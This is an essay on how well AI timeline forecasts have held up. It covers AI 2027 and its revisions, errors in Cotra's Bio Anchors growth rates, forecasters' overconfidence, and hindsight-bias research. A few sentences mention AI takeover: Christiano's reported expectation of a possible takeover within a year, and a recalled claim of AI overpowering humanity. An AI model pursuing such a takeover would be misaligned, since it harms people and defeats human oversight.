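*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. It presents this as the single most likely course of events, which is different from giving it a 50% chance of happening by then. A forecaster can think superintelligence is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year and still give a 60% chance that it will arrive later. Most readers missed this distinction, partly because the title contains a year.

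The group's dates have since moved in both directions. At the end of 2025 it published a new model that put fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which retells a story from *The Guardian*, presented this as an expert postponing the end of the world. It also quoted lead author Daniel Kokotajlo as writing that the group's estimates had been later than 2027 from the start and were now a little later.

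Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding at that point was late 2029. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). He moved it because METR's revised trend was steeper and because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought AI would need from three years to one. In November all the group's forecasters said that the superhuman AI researcher, an even more advanced system, would probably arrive in 2027.

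The Metaculus date moved steadily earlier, but the AI Futures Project's date moved several years later and then most of the way back within twelve months. The project's members deserve credit for publishing every change with reasons. But a forecast that changes this much on a few months of evidence should come with a wide range, and anyone who quotes only the central date will be misled each time it moves.

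The scenario's details have held up fairly well, but events have moved more slowly than it predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which would stretch the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 into 28. The transition would then run from August 2027 to about the end of 2028.

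On some measures the scenario was too slow. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The deadline for the central prediction is still almost 13 months away.

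Other forecasters changed their minds at the same time. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who once argued for the slower takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. If no takeover happens in that time, it won't prove him wrong, because he predicted only that one was possible.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Most of the scores above can't show whether forecasters were well calibrated, because they use only median forecasts.

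Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, tested his readers' calibration before any of the results were in. He asked them 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for many of these he asked for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the contestants in a major programming contest the best AI would beat. The readers' ranges for this question were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. At least half the readers will therefore be wrong, whereas only about a tenth would be if they were well calibrated.

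One such question is weak evidence, because even well-calibrated people will sometimes all be surprised at once. But Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question without looking at any outcomes, so surprises can't explain it. Readers could have made their ranges as wide as they liked. He saw the problem both in readers who thought AI would soon take everyone's job and in those who thought language models would never be useful.

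Todd checked his own ranges for five forecasts, and three included the actual outcome. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five is a small sample, but even people who follow AI full time seem to make such errors.

The same reasoning applies to current forecasts of AGI. In spring 2026, the expert panel's median answers gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Together, these give about a 20% chance by 2039. Lifland and colleagues set an even higher bar for ability, but gave a 35–65% chance that AI would meet it before 2028. They had six more months of evidence, and the panel also required AGI to be fairly cheap, but these differences can't account for the whole gap, so at least one group must be far too confident.

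John McCarthy, who named the field, avoided this problem in 1977 by saying that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", but that range was too wide to plan around.

### Which predictions people remember

The famous failed predictions are a biased sample. If a group of experts in the 1960s had said that AI would probably take a century, hardly anyone would quote them now. The AI Forecast Ledger selects predictions for their prominence, so its score of one in five describes only prominent predictions. It can't be compared with Levermore's ten out of 32, which comes from a fixed list of questions that everyone answered.

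AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several reasons why early predictions are published or recorded more often than late ones. People who think AI is ten years away have more reason to write a book about it than people who think it is a hundred years away. Record-keeping can make this bias worse. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The collection of predictions used in Armstrong and Sotala's study includes Kurzweil's prediction but has no entry for Kapor, who predicted the opposite.

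AI Impacts estimates that this kind of bias makes published dates less than a decade earlier than those in surveys, where everyone has to answer. Surveys of experts may also be biased. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and estimates that this makes experts' predictions decades earlier. That estimate now looks too large, or at least something else has outweighed the bias, since the dates AI experts gave in surveys have recently turned out to be too late.

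The record of past forecasts is also biased towards those that were too late. Suppose that experts in 2022 expect AI to reach some milestone in 2030. If AI reaches it in 2025, we know then that the forecast was too late, but if AI won't reach it until 2040, we can't tell that the forecast was too early until 2030 has passed. A record compiled today therefore includes the milestones that came surprisingly early and leaves out many that will come surprisingly late. For example, the researchers in the survey that put a major mathematical result in 2054 may have been far too optimistic about other things that haven't happened yet.

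Forecasts for a fixed date avoid this problem, so the AI Digest survey is one of the fairest tests available. It shows a smaller bias than the famous examples. Three of the five benchmark results were within a few points of the forecast or below it, the other two were higher, and revenue was nearly double the forecast. So recent forecasts of test scores and sales have probably been too low on the whole. Forecasts of robotics, and of how much the public would worry about AI, have been too high.

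Moving every date in the same direction would be the wrong way to correct for this. Levermore tried it on the 2016 survey, where the researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing by 1.2 worsened it to 0.24. With a factor of 1.5, the score was 0.27 for later dates and 0.29 for earlier ones. The researchers' dates had been too late for text and too early for games, so no single adjustment could have fixed both.

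## Why is timing hard to predict even when the direction is clear?

A forecaster only needs to know that a technology is possible and that people will keep working on it to predict that it will arrive. Predicting when it will arrive also requires knowing how much work is left and how fast that work will go. A modest error in the estimated speed can move the date by decades.

### Easy and hard calls

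Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI separate "easy calls" from "hard calls" in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* They consider it an easy call that AI smarter than people is coming, but a hard call what year it will arrive. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, wrote a letter warning the United States about atomic weapons. He couldn't have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years, because the date depended on how much the government would spend as well as on physics.

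In 1901, Wilbur Wright knew as much about flying machines as almost anyone, but, discouraged by failed experiments, he said that people wouldn't fly for a thousand years. He and his brother flew in 1903. About two months before their flight, *The New York Times* had estimated that a flying machine was one to ten million years away, reasoning from how long evolution would take to give a bird working wings.

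In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay written as an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky explained why he thought it was easy to predict that AGI would eventually arrive. He argued that researchers keep working on the problem and making progress, and that human brains prove it has a solution. These reasons don't help predict the year AGI will arrive.

The bomb and the aeroplane make it look easier than it is to predict which technologies will arrive, because both did. People have also been sure of technologies that never came. But the two examples show that someone can understand a technology better than almost anyone and still have little idea when it will arrive.

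### How Bio Anchors reached 2052

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when a company would be able to pay for it.

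Cotra had no trend to extend to estimate how much computation would be needed, so she used the human brain as proof that some amount is enough. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains several ways to estimate that amount from the brain, and Cotra gave each a weight. Three of these, the "horizon" anchors in the table, differ in how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped.

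| Anchor | What it counts | Arithmetic operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
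| Long horizon | As for short, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the last 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was roughly a trillion times higher.

To project the cost, she extended three trends. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. After 2025, she expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. The full model also included a quick rise in spending before 2025 and limits on each trend. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by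 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

### One wrong growth rate

Scott Alexander compared these assumptions with later events in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He puts the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year, and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow by D factors of ten is

T = D / log₁₀(g)

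Davidson's estimate of the length of takeoff, published by Open Philanthropy, is also based on dividing a distance by an average speed. The last column of the table below does this for a hypothetical near-human range that spans four orders of magnitude.

| Growth per year | Twelve factors of ten | Date, from GPT-3 in mid-2020 | Four factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's three trends multiplied) | 30.2 years | 2050 | 10.1 years |
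| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for Cotra) | 21.6 years | 2042 | 7.2 years |
| 8.3-fold (the same, with algorithms corrected) | 13.1 years | 2033 | 4.4 years |
| 10.7-fold (actual growth) | 11.7 years | 2032 | 3.9 years |

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Correcting that number alone removes 8.5 years of the 9.9-year gap between the forecasts based on Alexander's two rates.

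Alexander's figure of 3.6 is probably too high, though. It would put the date in the early 2040s, while the 2.5-fold growth from Cotra's own trends puts it close to her median. He also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical computation, before algorithmic improvements, so he may have copied the wrong number. If so, her growth rate threw the forecast off by closer to 18 years than ten, which strengthens his argument.

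Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about classifying photographs. The computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as they can on a narrow test. Later research found that efficiency can improve ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Even if Cotra had used the photograph trend unchanged, growth would have been about 4.7-fold instead of 3.6-fold, and her forecast would have moved by less than four years.

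She had warned readers about this. When she shared *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the estimates as "very much in flux", and the report said that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that such a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned the rate for algorithms almost in passing. Yudkowsky joked that adjusting this rate had let her arrive at thirty years, which is how far away forecasters always put AI, according to an old saying.

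The anchors mattered too, and by more than Alexander allows when he says their differences hardly count over a distance of twelve factors of ten. He is right that dropping the highest and lowest barely moves the median, because they roughly cancel out. But the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are five factors of ten apart. Crossing that distance takes nine years at 3.6-fold annual growth, nearly as long as the gap between the dates he gets from his two growth rates. At 10.7-fold growth it takes about five years, so a wrong guess about the distance matters less when growth is faster.

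Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra's final forecast was too confident because she had given important quantities, such as the rate at which algorithms improve, a single value instead of a range. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the middle of today's forecasts. If she had kept the distance at twelve factors of ten but given equal chances to growth of 2.5-fold, 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year, a third of her probability would have been on a date around 2032.

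Researchers still disagree about how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but it measures how quickly developers learn to match a level that someone has already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The objection seems right for predicting when new abilities will arrive, since catching up is easier than going first. But if even the 16-fold rate applied to the best models, effective compute would grow a trillionfold in under seven years.

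### Would better inputs have rescued it?

Alexander thinks Cotra got the hard parts right. AI has improved largely because companies built huge data centres, and spending and chip prices have changed roughly as she expected. He counts only two breaks in the main trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons in 2024. He argues that with better estimates of growth rates, the same model would have given a date that seemed surprisingly early in 2020 but still looked sensible six years later.

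His evidence is John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, which moved the date when AI could do all the economy's work from 2040 to about 2030. But Crox made two changes, and correcting the growth rates moved the date only to late 2034. He also cut the computation needed for full automation about 5,000-fold, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do around 2.5% of the work in AI research. Nobody could have known that in 2020. Better growth rates would have helped Cotra a great deal, but on Crox's figures they account for only about half of the correction.

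Forecasters also struggle to know in advance which smooth trend to extend. The photograph trend was smooth, with six programs close to one curve over seven years, but it was the wrong trend to extend to language models.

Trends may be more reliable over shorter periods. Confusing 3.6-fold annual growth with 10.7-fold shifts the predicted date of a 100-fold increase by less than two years, but shifts that of a trillion-fold increase by about ten. *Epoch impact report 2025* summarises work for Google DeepMind in which Epoch AI extended the growth in computation, electricity and data to 2030 and found that developers could probably overcome each of the likely bottlenecks.

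A reply to Alexander on LessWrong argues that the method was bad regardless of the numbers used. People often make good rough estimates by multiplying several guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, and the answer will typically be off by less than a factor of five. The reply includes an estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States, made this way, that was off by about a factor of ten. It still accepts the method for questions such as how much good malaria nets do, where people have some idea of every quantity involved. But nobody knew how much computation AGI would need, so that guess could have been wrong by any amount.

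The reply also criticises the evolution anchor, in which tiny worms called nematodes account for over 90% of the computation. It compares Cotra to an economist whose forecast for next year includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of rich aliens. These two possibilities might cancel out and leave a reasonable middle estimate, but a prime minister would still question the rest of the forecast.

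These are fair criticisms of how Cotra estimated the computation AGI needs, but they explain less of her error than the reply suggests. Because the computation available grows exponentially, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about three years at the actual growth rate.

The reply's best point is that Cotra's model didn't measure the effect of letting reasoning models work longer on each problem, which produced much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 took only two or three times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace bigger training runs for long. Alexander could also count reasoning as another algorithmic improvement. But if every new method counts as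 faster growth in effective compute, the trend will always seem to have continued, which makes it less useful for prediction.

Cotra's median of 2050 does look much too late, and Yudkowsky was right to distrust it. The reply concludes that he was right and she was wrong, but he gave no precise date to score. He also distrusted 2050 partly because he suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond its level, which has not happened so far. He therefore expected AGI to need different methods.

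Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) as a rough upper limit on the date. He argued that once a company can afford to build AI by brute force, someone will probably have done it that way or found a cheaper way. On this reading, the report is compatible with AI arriving in 2032. But Cotra described her probabilities as "a rough central estimate", and an upper limit of 2050 is little help to someone who needs to know whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2045.

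### Other ways to miss the date

Forecasters often don't say exactly which event they are predicting. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. The main reason she gave was that she was now forecasting a less demanding milestone. She had been imagining AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the rest would soon follow.

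A forecaster can also leave out a step that nobody knows about yet. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by around 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers were that fast by then, but Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a mind, and training today's AI takes far more. He had little reason to include training, since most AI programs in 1988 had no long training phase.

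Karnofsky thinks Moravec still did well for someone looking decades ahead without a plan for building AI. That is generous but defensible. GPT-4, the best candidate for the first near-human AI, came out 13 years after the date Moravec predicted and 35 years after his book. AI's ability to learn on the job may be a similar missing step in today's forecasts.

Investment is hard to predict because it depends on what investors believe about AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how Davidson's model deals with this by including a "wake-up" date, after which investment rises sharply. Recent spending shows how sudden such a rise can be. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips shipped by one supplier, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year. But Crox thinks spending on training can keep growing about 2.5-fold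 a year only until around 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

AI's own help with research could make the date earlier. Cotra left this out of the 2020 model, and when Davidson tried to include it, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Both effects can begin after AI enters the near-human range. Suppose effective compute is growing 10.7-fold a year, and AI is halfway across a range four factors of ten wide when one or both of these changes happen.

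| What happens at the halfway point | Time to cross the whole range |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.9 years |
| Spending stops growing | 5.1 years |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | 2.9 years |
| Both | 3.5 years |

So even a forecaster who knew the width of the range and the current growth rate exactly could be wrong by a year in either direction.

New methods can also break a trend, and they are especially hard to account for when researchers previously had no way to use extra computing power. Yudkowsky's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the answers of 107 models. A modern developer would train one big model instead, but in 2007 larger networks hardly helped and deeper ones didn't work.

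If better algorithms only ever reduced the computing power needed for a task at a steady rate, someone with 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo by using perhaps 16 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky thinks this is absurd, and he is surely right, because researchers in 2006 didn't know how to train such a network, however much computing power they had. A growth rate measured before researchers discover a method like this is a poor guide to progress afterwards.

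### From two dates to a duration

The time AI spends near human level is the difference between two uncertain dates, so it can be much easier or much harder to predict than either of them, depending on whether their errors go together. If the standard deviations of the errors are σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard deviation of the duration is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

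Suppose the error in each date has a standard deviation of 3 years. If the errors are independent, the duration between the dates has a standard deviation of 4.2 years, more than for either date. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, they mostly cancel and the standard deviation of the duration falls to 1.3 years.

A forecaster who gets the growth rate wrong will misdate AI's entry into the human-level range and its exit in the same direction. Suppose AI enters the range eight factors of ten beyond GPT-3 and leaves it at twelve. A forecaster who expects growth of 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold will predict entry 6.6 years too late and exit 9.9 years too late, but will overestimate the duration by only 3.3 years. If the growth rate is right but both edges are a hundred times further away than the forecaster thought, both dates will be wrong by the same amount and the predicted duration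 will be correct.

Other errors affect only when AI leaves the range. A spending limit in 2030 or AI-accelerated research in 2027 can't change when AI entered the range in 2023. The errors in the entry and exit dates can even go in opposite directions, if a spending boom brings AI into the range early and the money then runs out, delaying its exit. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two errors, the standard deviation of the duration rises to 5.2 years.

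People in December 2026 already know roughly when AI entered the range. How much this helps them predict when it will leave depends on the same correlation. If it is 0.9, learning the exact entry date cuts the standard deviation of the exit date from 3 years to 1.3. If the errors in the two dates are independent, it doesn't help at all. Recent history can correct mistakes like the slow growth rate in Bio Anchors, but it is a much poorer guide to when spending will level off or how much AI will speed up its own development.

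### Does uncertainty favour late dates?

A forecast can be wrong in either direction, so finding that it is unreliable doesn't by itself mean that AI is further away. Alexander calls it the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to argue that because nobody can be sure when AI will come, there is no need to worry yet. Suppose a forecast is a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of ten years, which gives about a 7% chance of AI before 2030. If the forecaster decides that they know less than they thought and doubles the standard deviation, that chance rises to 23%, and the chance that AI arrives after 2060 rises by the same amount.

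Uncertainty about how fast effective compute will grow can make the average forecast later. Suppose effective compute must grow by twelve factors of ten to reach AI, and is equally likely to grow by half a factor of ten a year, one factor or one and a half. The wait is then 24, 12 or 8 years. The average is nearly 15 years, because slow growth adds more time than fast growth removes. But the median is still 12 years, and AI is as likely to arrive in 8 years as in 24.

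Forecasters need a specific reason to move a whole forecast earlier or later. Yudkowsky gives a reason to move it earlier: researchers learn more each year and rarely forget it, so an estimate that assumes today's methods will tend to be too high. Moravec's missing training phase is a reason to move it later, since forecasters are likely to overlook steps that nobody has discovered. The weight each reason deserves depends on how close existing systems are. Unknown steps were a bigger worry in 1988, when nothing resembled a general AI, than they are now.

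Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he and Cotra both tended to push their dates later because they felt a claim as dramatic as transformative AI carried a burden of proof. Cotra had similarly assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than an estimated trend, which was itself far too slow. Choosing late dates lowers a forecaster's risk of sounding foolish, but when deciding when to prepare, it is more cautious to take early dates seriously.

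## Do people become overconfident about timing in hindsight?

Forecasters can learn from a missed date only if they remember what they predicted, and people don't remember their predictions reliably. Once they know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, or that they foresaw it themselves. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It probably affects memories of AI forecasts too, but the best-known experiments asked people whether something would happen, not when.

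### Four mistakes that look alike

Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2020 that AI will prove a famous theorem around 2050, and is 90% sure that it will happen between 2045 and 2060. AI then proves it in 2026. The forecaster might make any of four mistakes, which people often confuse with one another.

| Mistake | What the forecaster says | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow a range | "I'm 90% sure it will be between 2045 and 2060." | Many such ranges, compared with the results |
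| False memory | "I said it would be around 2035." | The written forecast |
| Inevitability | "With that much money, it was bound to happen by 2026." | The views of people who don't know the result |
| Timing excuse | "I was right about AI and only off on timing." | How much of the original claim was about the date |

The first mistake doesn't involve hindsight, because the forecaster chooses the range before anyone knows the result. Carlini found it in his readers' forecasts before any of the answers were known. The other three happen afterwards. People who misremember their forecast don't notice that they missed, while people who make a timing excuse admit the miss but treat it as unimportant. Someone who thinks the last date was inevitable may also repeat the first mistake by being too sure of the next one.

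### The Gurkha war

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiment from 1975. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the account, while others also read a final sentence giving one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

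| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate from students told this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Three of the four endings were false, so real knowledge of the war can't explain the pattern. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different stories. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

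The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In one version, students who thought the British had won rated the importance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. People looking back on AI from 2026 may similarly find the growth in computing power much more important than it seemed in 2015.

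Fischhoff then asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They overestimated how much they would have known.

### Nixon's trips

The students in the Gurkha experiment had made no forecasts, so it could not test whether people misremember them. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) did test this. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for 15 possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their probabilities, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

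About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% when they answered about two weeks after their forecasts and 84% after three to six months. Forecasts about AI often look years ahead, which leaves much more time for memories to change.

Based on lines fitted to the median answers, a student who had given an event a 30% chance would typically remember giving it about 65% if they believed it had happened, and about 26% if they believed it hadn't. These figures are rough because some of the medians come from five or fewer answers.

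The original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except that too many unlikely events happened. Students thought that about 10% of the events they had given no chance had occurred. Most of these surprises were missing from the forecasts they remembered making. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate why this matters with the example of a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50%. After being caught unprepared, the forecaster resolves to be ready for events with a 50% chance, and so is unprepared again the next time an event with a 30% chance happens.

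The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the study to intelligence analysts, who rarely seem, or let themselves seem, very surprised by events.

### From memory to overconfidence

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three levels. People may misremember what they predicted, think the outcome was bound to come about, or believe they personally saw it coming, which Roese and Vohs call foreseeability. Someone can think an event was inevitable without claiming to have predicted it, but a person who claims to have known it would happen usually also implies that it was inevitable.

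Roese and Vohs think foreseeability has the strongest link to overconfidence, because it concerns a person's own ability. In one experiment they describe, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those told they were right later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. In another, encouraging hindsight bias about horse races made people more confident about similar bets and more willing to place them. Someone who correctly guessed the year of one AI milestone could likewise come to trust their judgement about all the others.

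A good story makes an outcome seem more inevitable. Roese and Vohs explain that people can see that many causes will affect the future, but tend to settle on one when they look back. The history of AI now has a simple story, in which companies bought more computing power and the models got better. That story leaves out the many methods that failed and the people who doubted that bigger models would keep improving.

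### How large is the bias?

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.36 to 0.42. If answers follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who don't know the outcome would rate it as less likely than a typical person who does.

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That converts to about 0.35 standard deviations if the compared groups are the same size, so the two reviews roughly agree.

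Attempts to repeat the classic experiment have had mixed results. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered replication also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this study, another failed replication and a successful one. The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. The two failures may not be independent, because both added questions about depression and reported their results in almost the same words. FORRT also records that Chen's team replicated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40.

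The bias therefore seems real but modest on average, and its size varies a lot between experiments. The Brazilian study gives reason for caution about the classic design, in which people imagine not knowing an outcome. Unlike the Nixon study, it did not test whether people misremember forecasts they actually made, which is the more important question for AI.

Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Roese and Vohs recommend explaining how things could have turned out differently, which reduced the bias in a study of doctors' diagnoses. They suggest two or three alternatives at most, because struggling to think of more can make the real outcome seem even more certain. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, so this remedy may not be reliable.

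### Does the bias apply to dates?

None of these experiments asked people to predict when something would happen and later recall the date. The closest are studies with "almanac" questions, such as the distance from Minneapolis to Chicago, in which people estimate a number, learn the answer and try to remember their estimate. A predicted year is also a number, so people's memory of it could shift towards the truth in the same way. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions than for real events, but those questions have fixed answers that people can look up, unlike the year in which AI will match the best people.

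The Nixon study suggests that the bias may be weaker when a deadline passes and nothing happens. For events they thought hadn't occurred, only 57% of the students generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had, which is not clearly different from chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may hardly notice when something doesn't happen. If the same is true of AI, people will misremember mainly their forecasts of milestones that came surprisingly early. Forecasters whose predicted year passes without the milestone are more likely to remember the forecast and have to explain why it was wrong.

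### "Just off on timing"

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described how political experts defended their failed forecasts. Some said they had almost been right, or that an unforeseeable shock had upset a sound prediction. Others said they were merely off on timing and the event would still happen. Someone who wrongly predicted that a country would break up within five years could use this defense for decades.

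The excuse that only the timing was wrong is sometimes correct. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true at his own company at most about a year late, so it would be unreasonable to treat him like someone who predicted a technology that never came. But Herbert Simon deserves little credit for expecting a computer chess champion in ten years when it took 40. The date set his forecast apart, since many people thought that computers would eventually win.

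Anyone who makes this excuse also needs to give a new deadline, because otherwise a prediction of AI "within five years" can be extended indefinitely. The excuse works better for people whose predictions were too early than for those whose predictions were too late. Someone who expected a proof in 2050 and saw it arrive in 2026 can't say that the prediction will soon come true. That person is more likely to remember having said 2035, or to stress having always believed that AI could do it.

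### The dispute over the village idiot and Einstein

In 2025 a critic wrote on social media that Yudkowsky's chart, which placed the village idiot and Einstein close together, had turned out to be completely wrong. In response, Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance between them, but he also claimed a win. He said that this was one of the few cases in which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey had proved him right.

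Readers on LessWrong then argued about what the chart had meant. One called it the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong. Another replied that the chart was about the huge space above Einstein, not how long AI would take to cross the human range. The first reader apologised for being sloppy and withdrew the criticism. Yudkowsky then told the first reader that the original criticism was right, and that he had been wrong about how long the crossing would take.

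The chart had no dates or units, so it couldn't settle the question. A former MIRI employee remembered a much stronger claim, that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. They thought many predictions that people around MIRI made at the time only made sense on that assumption. Hindsight may have distorted this memory, but Yudkowsky's written definition of "fast" as weeks or hours supports it.

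We can score the concession by both the weeks-or-hours standard and the 7% standard. Seven per cent of 75 years is 5.25 years.

| Model that reached the village idiot | Weeks to December 2026 | Share of AI's history | When 5¼ years run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 340 | 8.5% | September 2025 |
| GPT-4 | about 195 | 4.8% | June 2028 |
| GPT-4o | about 135 | 3.4% | August 2029 |
| o1 | about 105 | 2.6% | March 2030 |

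Judged by whether AI passed through human level in weeks or hours, the chart was wrong in every row. A different kind of AI could still pass through it that quickly, but that wouldn't make the chart a good guide to language models.

The 7% standard gives a better result, but he declared success too soon. His figure probably counts from GPT-3, which was a little over five years old at the time, and AI had not yet reached Einstein's level. If the count starts with GPT-4o or o1, as he suggested, the period had barely begun. By November 2026, AI had arguably reached that level in mathematics by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That was about two years after o1, well within the 7% limit, but more than six years after GPT-3, which is over it. For ordinary office work, the period has not yet ended.

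Measuring the distance as a share of the journey fits the original picture, which showed relative distances along a line. This measure can also show a slow passage, as it does for chess programs, which spent nearly their whole history in the human range. But the result depends on how long AI took to reach that range, and a longer wait makes the same passage look quicker. If AI had reached the village idiot after 15 years and Einstein after 20, the same five-year gap would have been a quarter of the journey.

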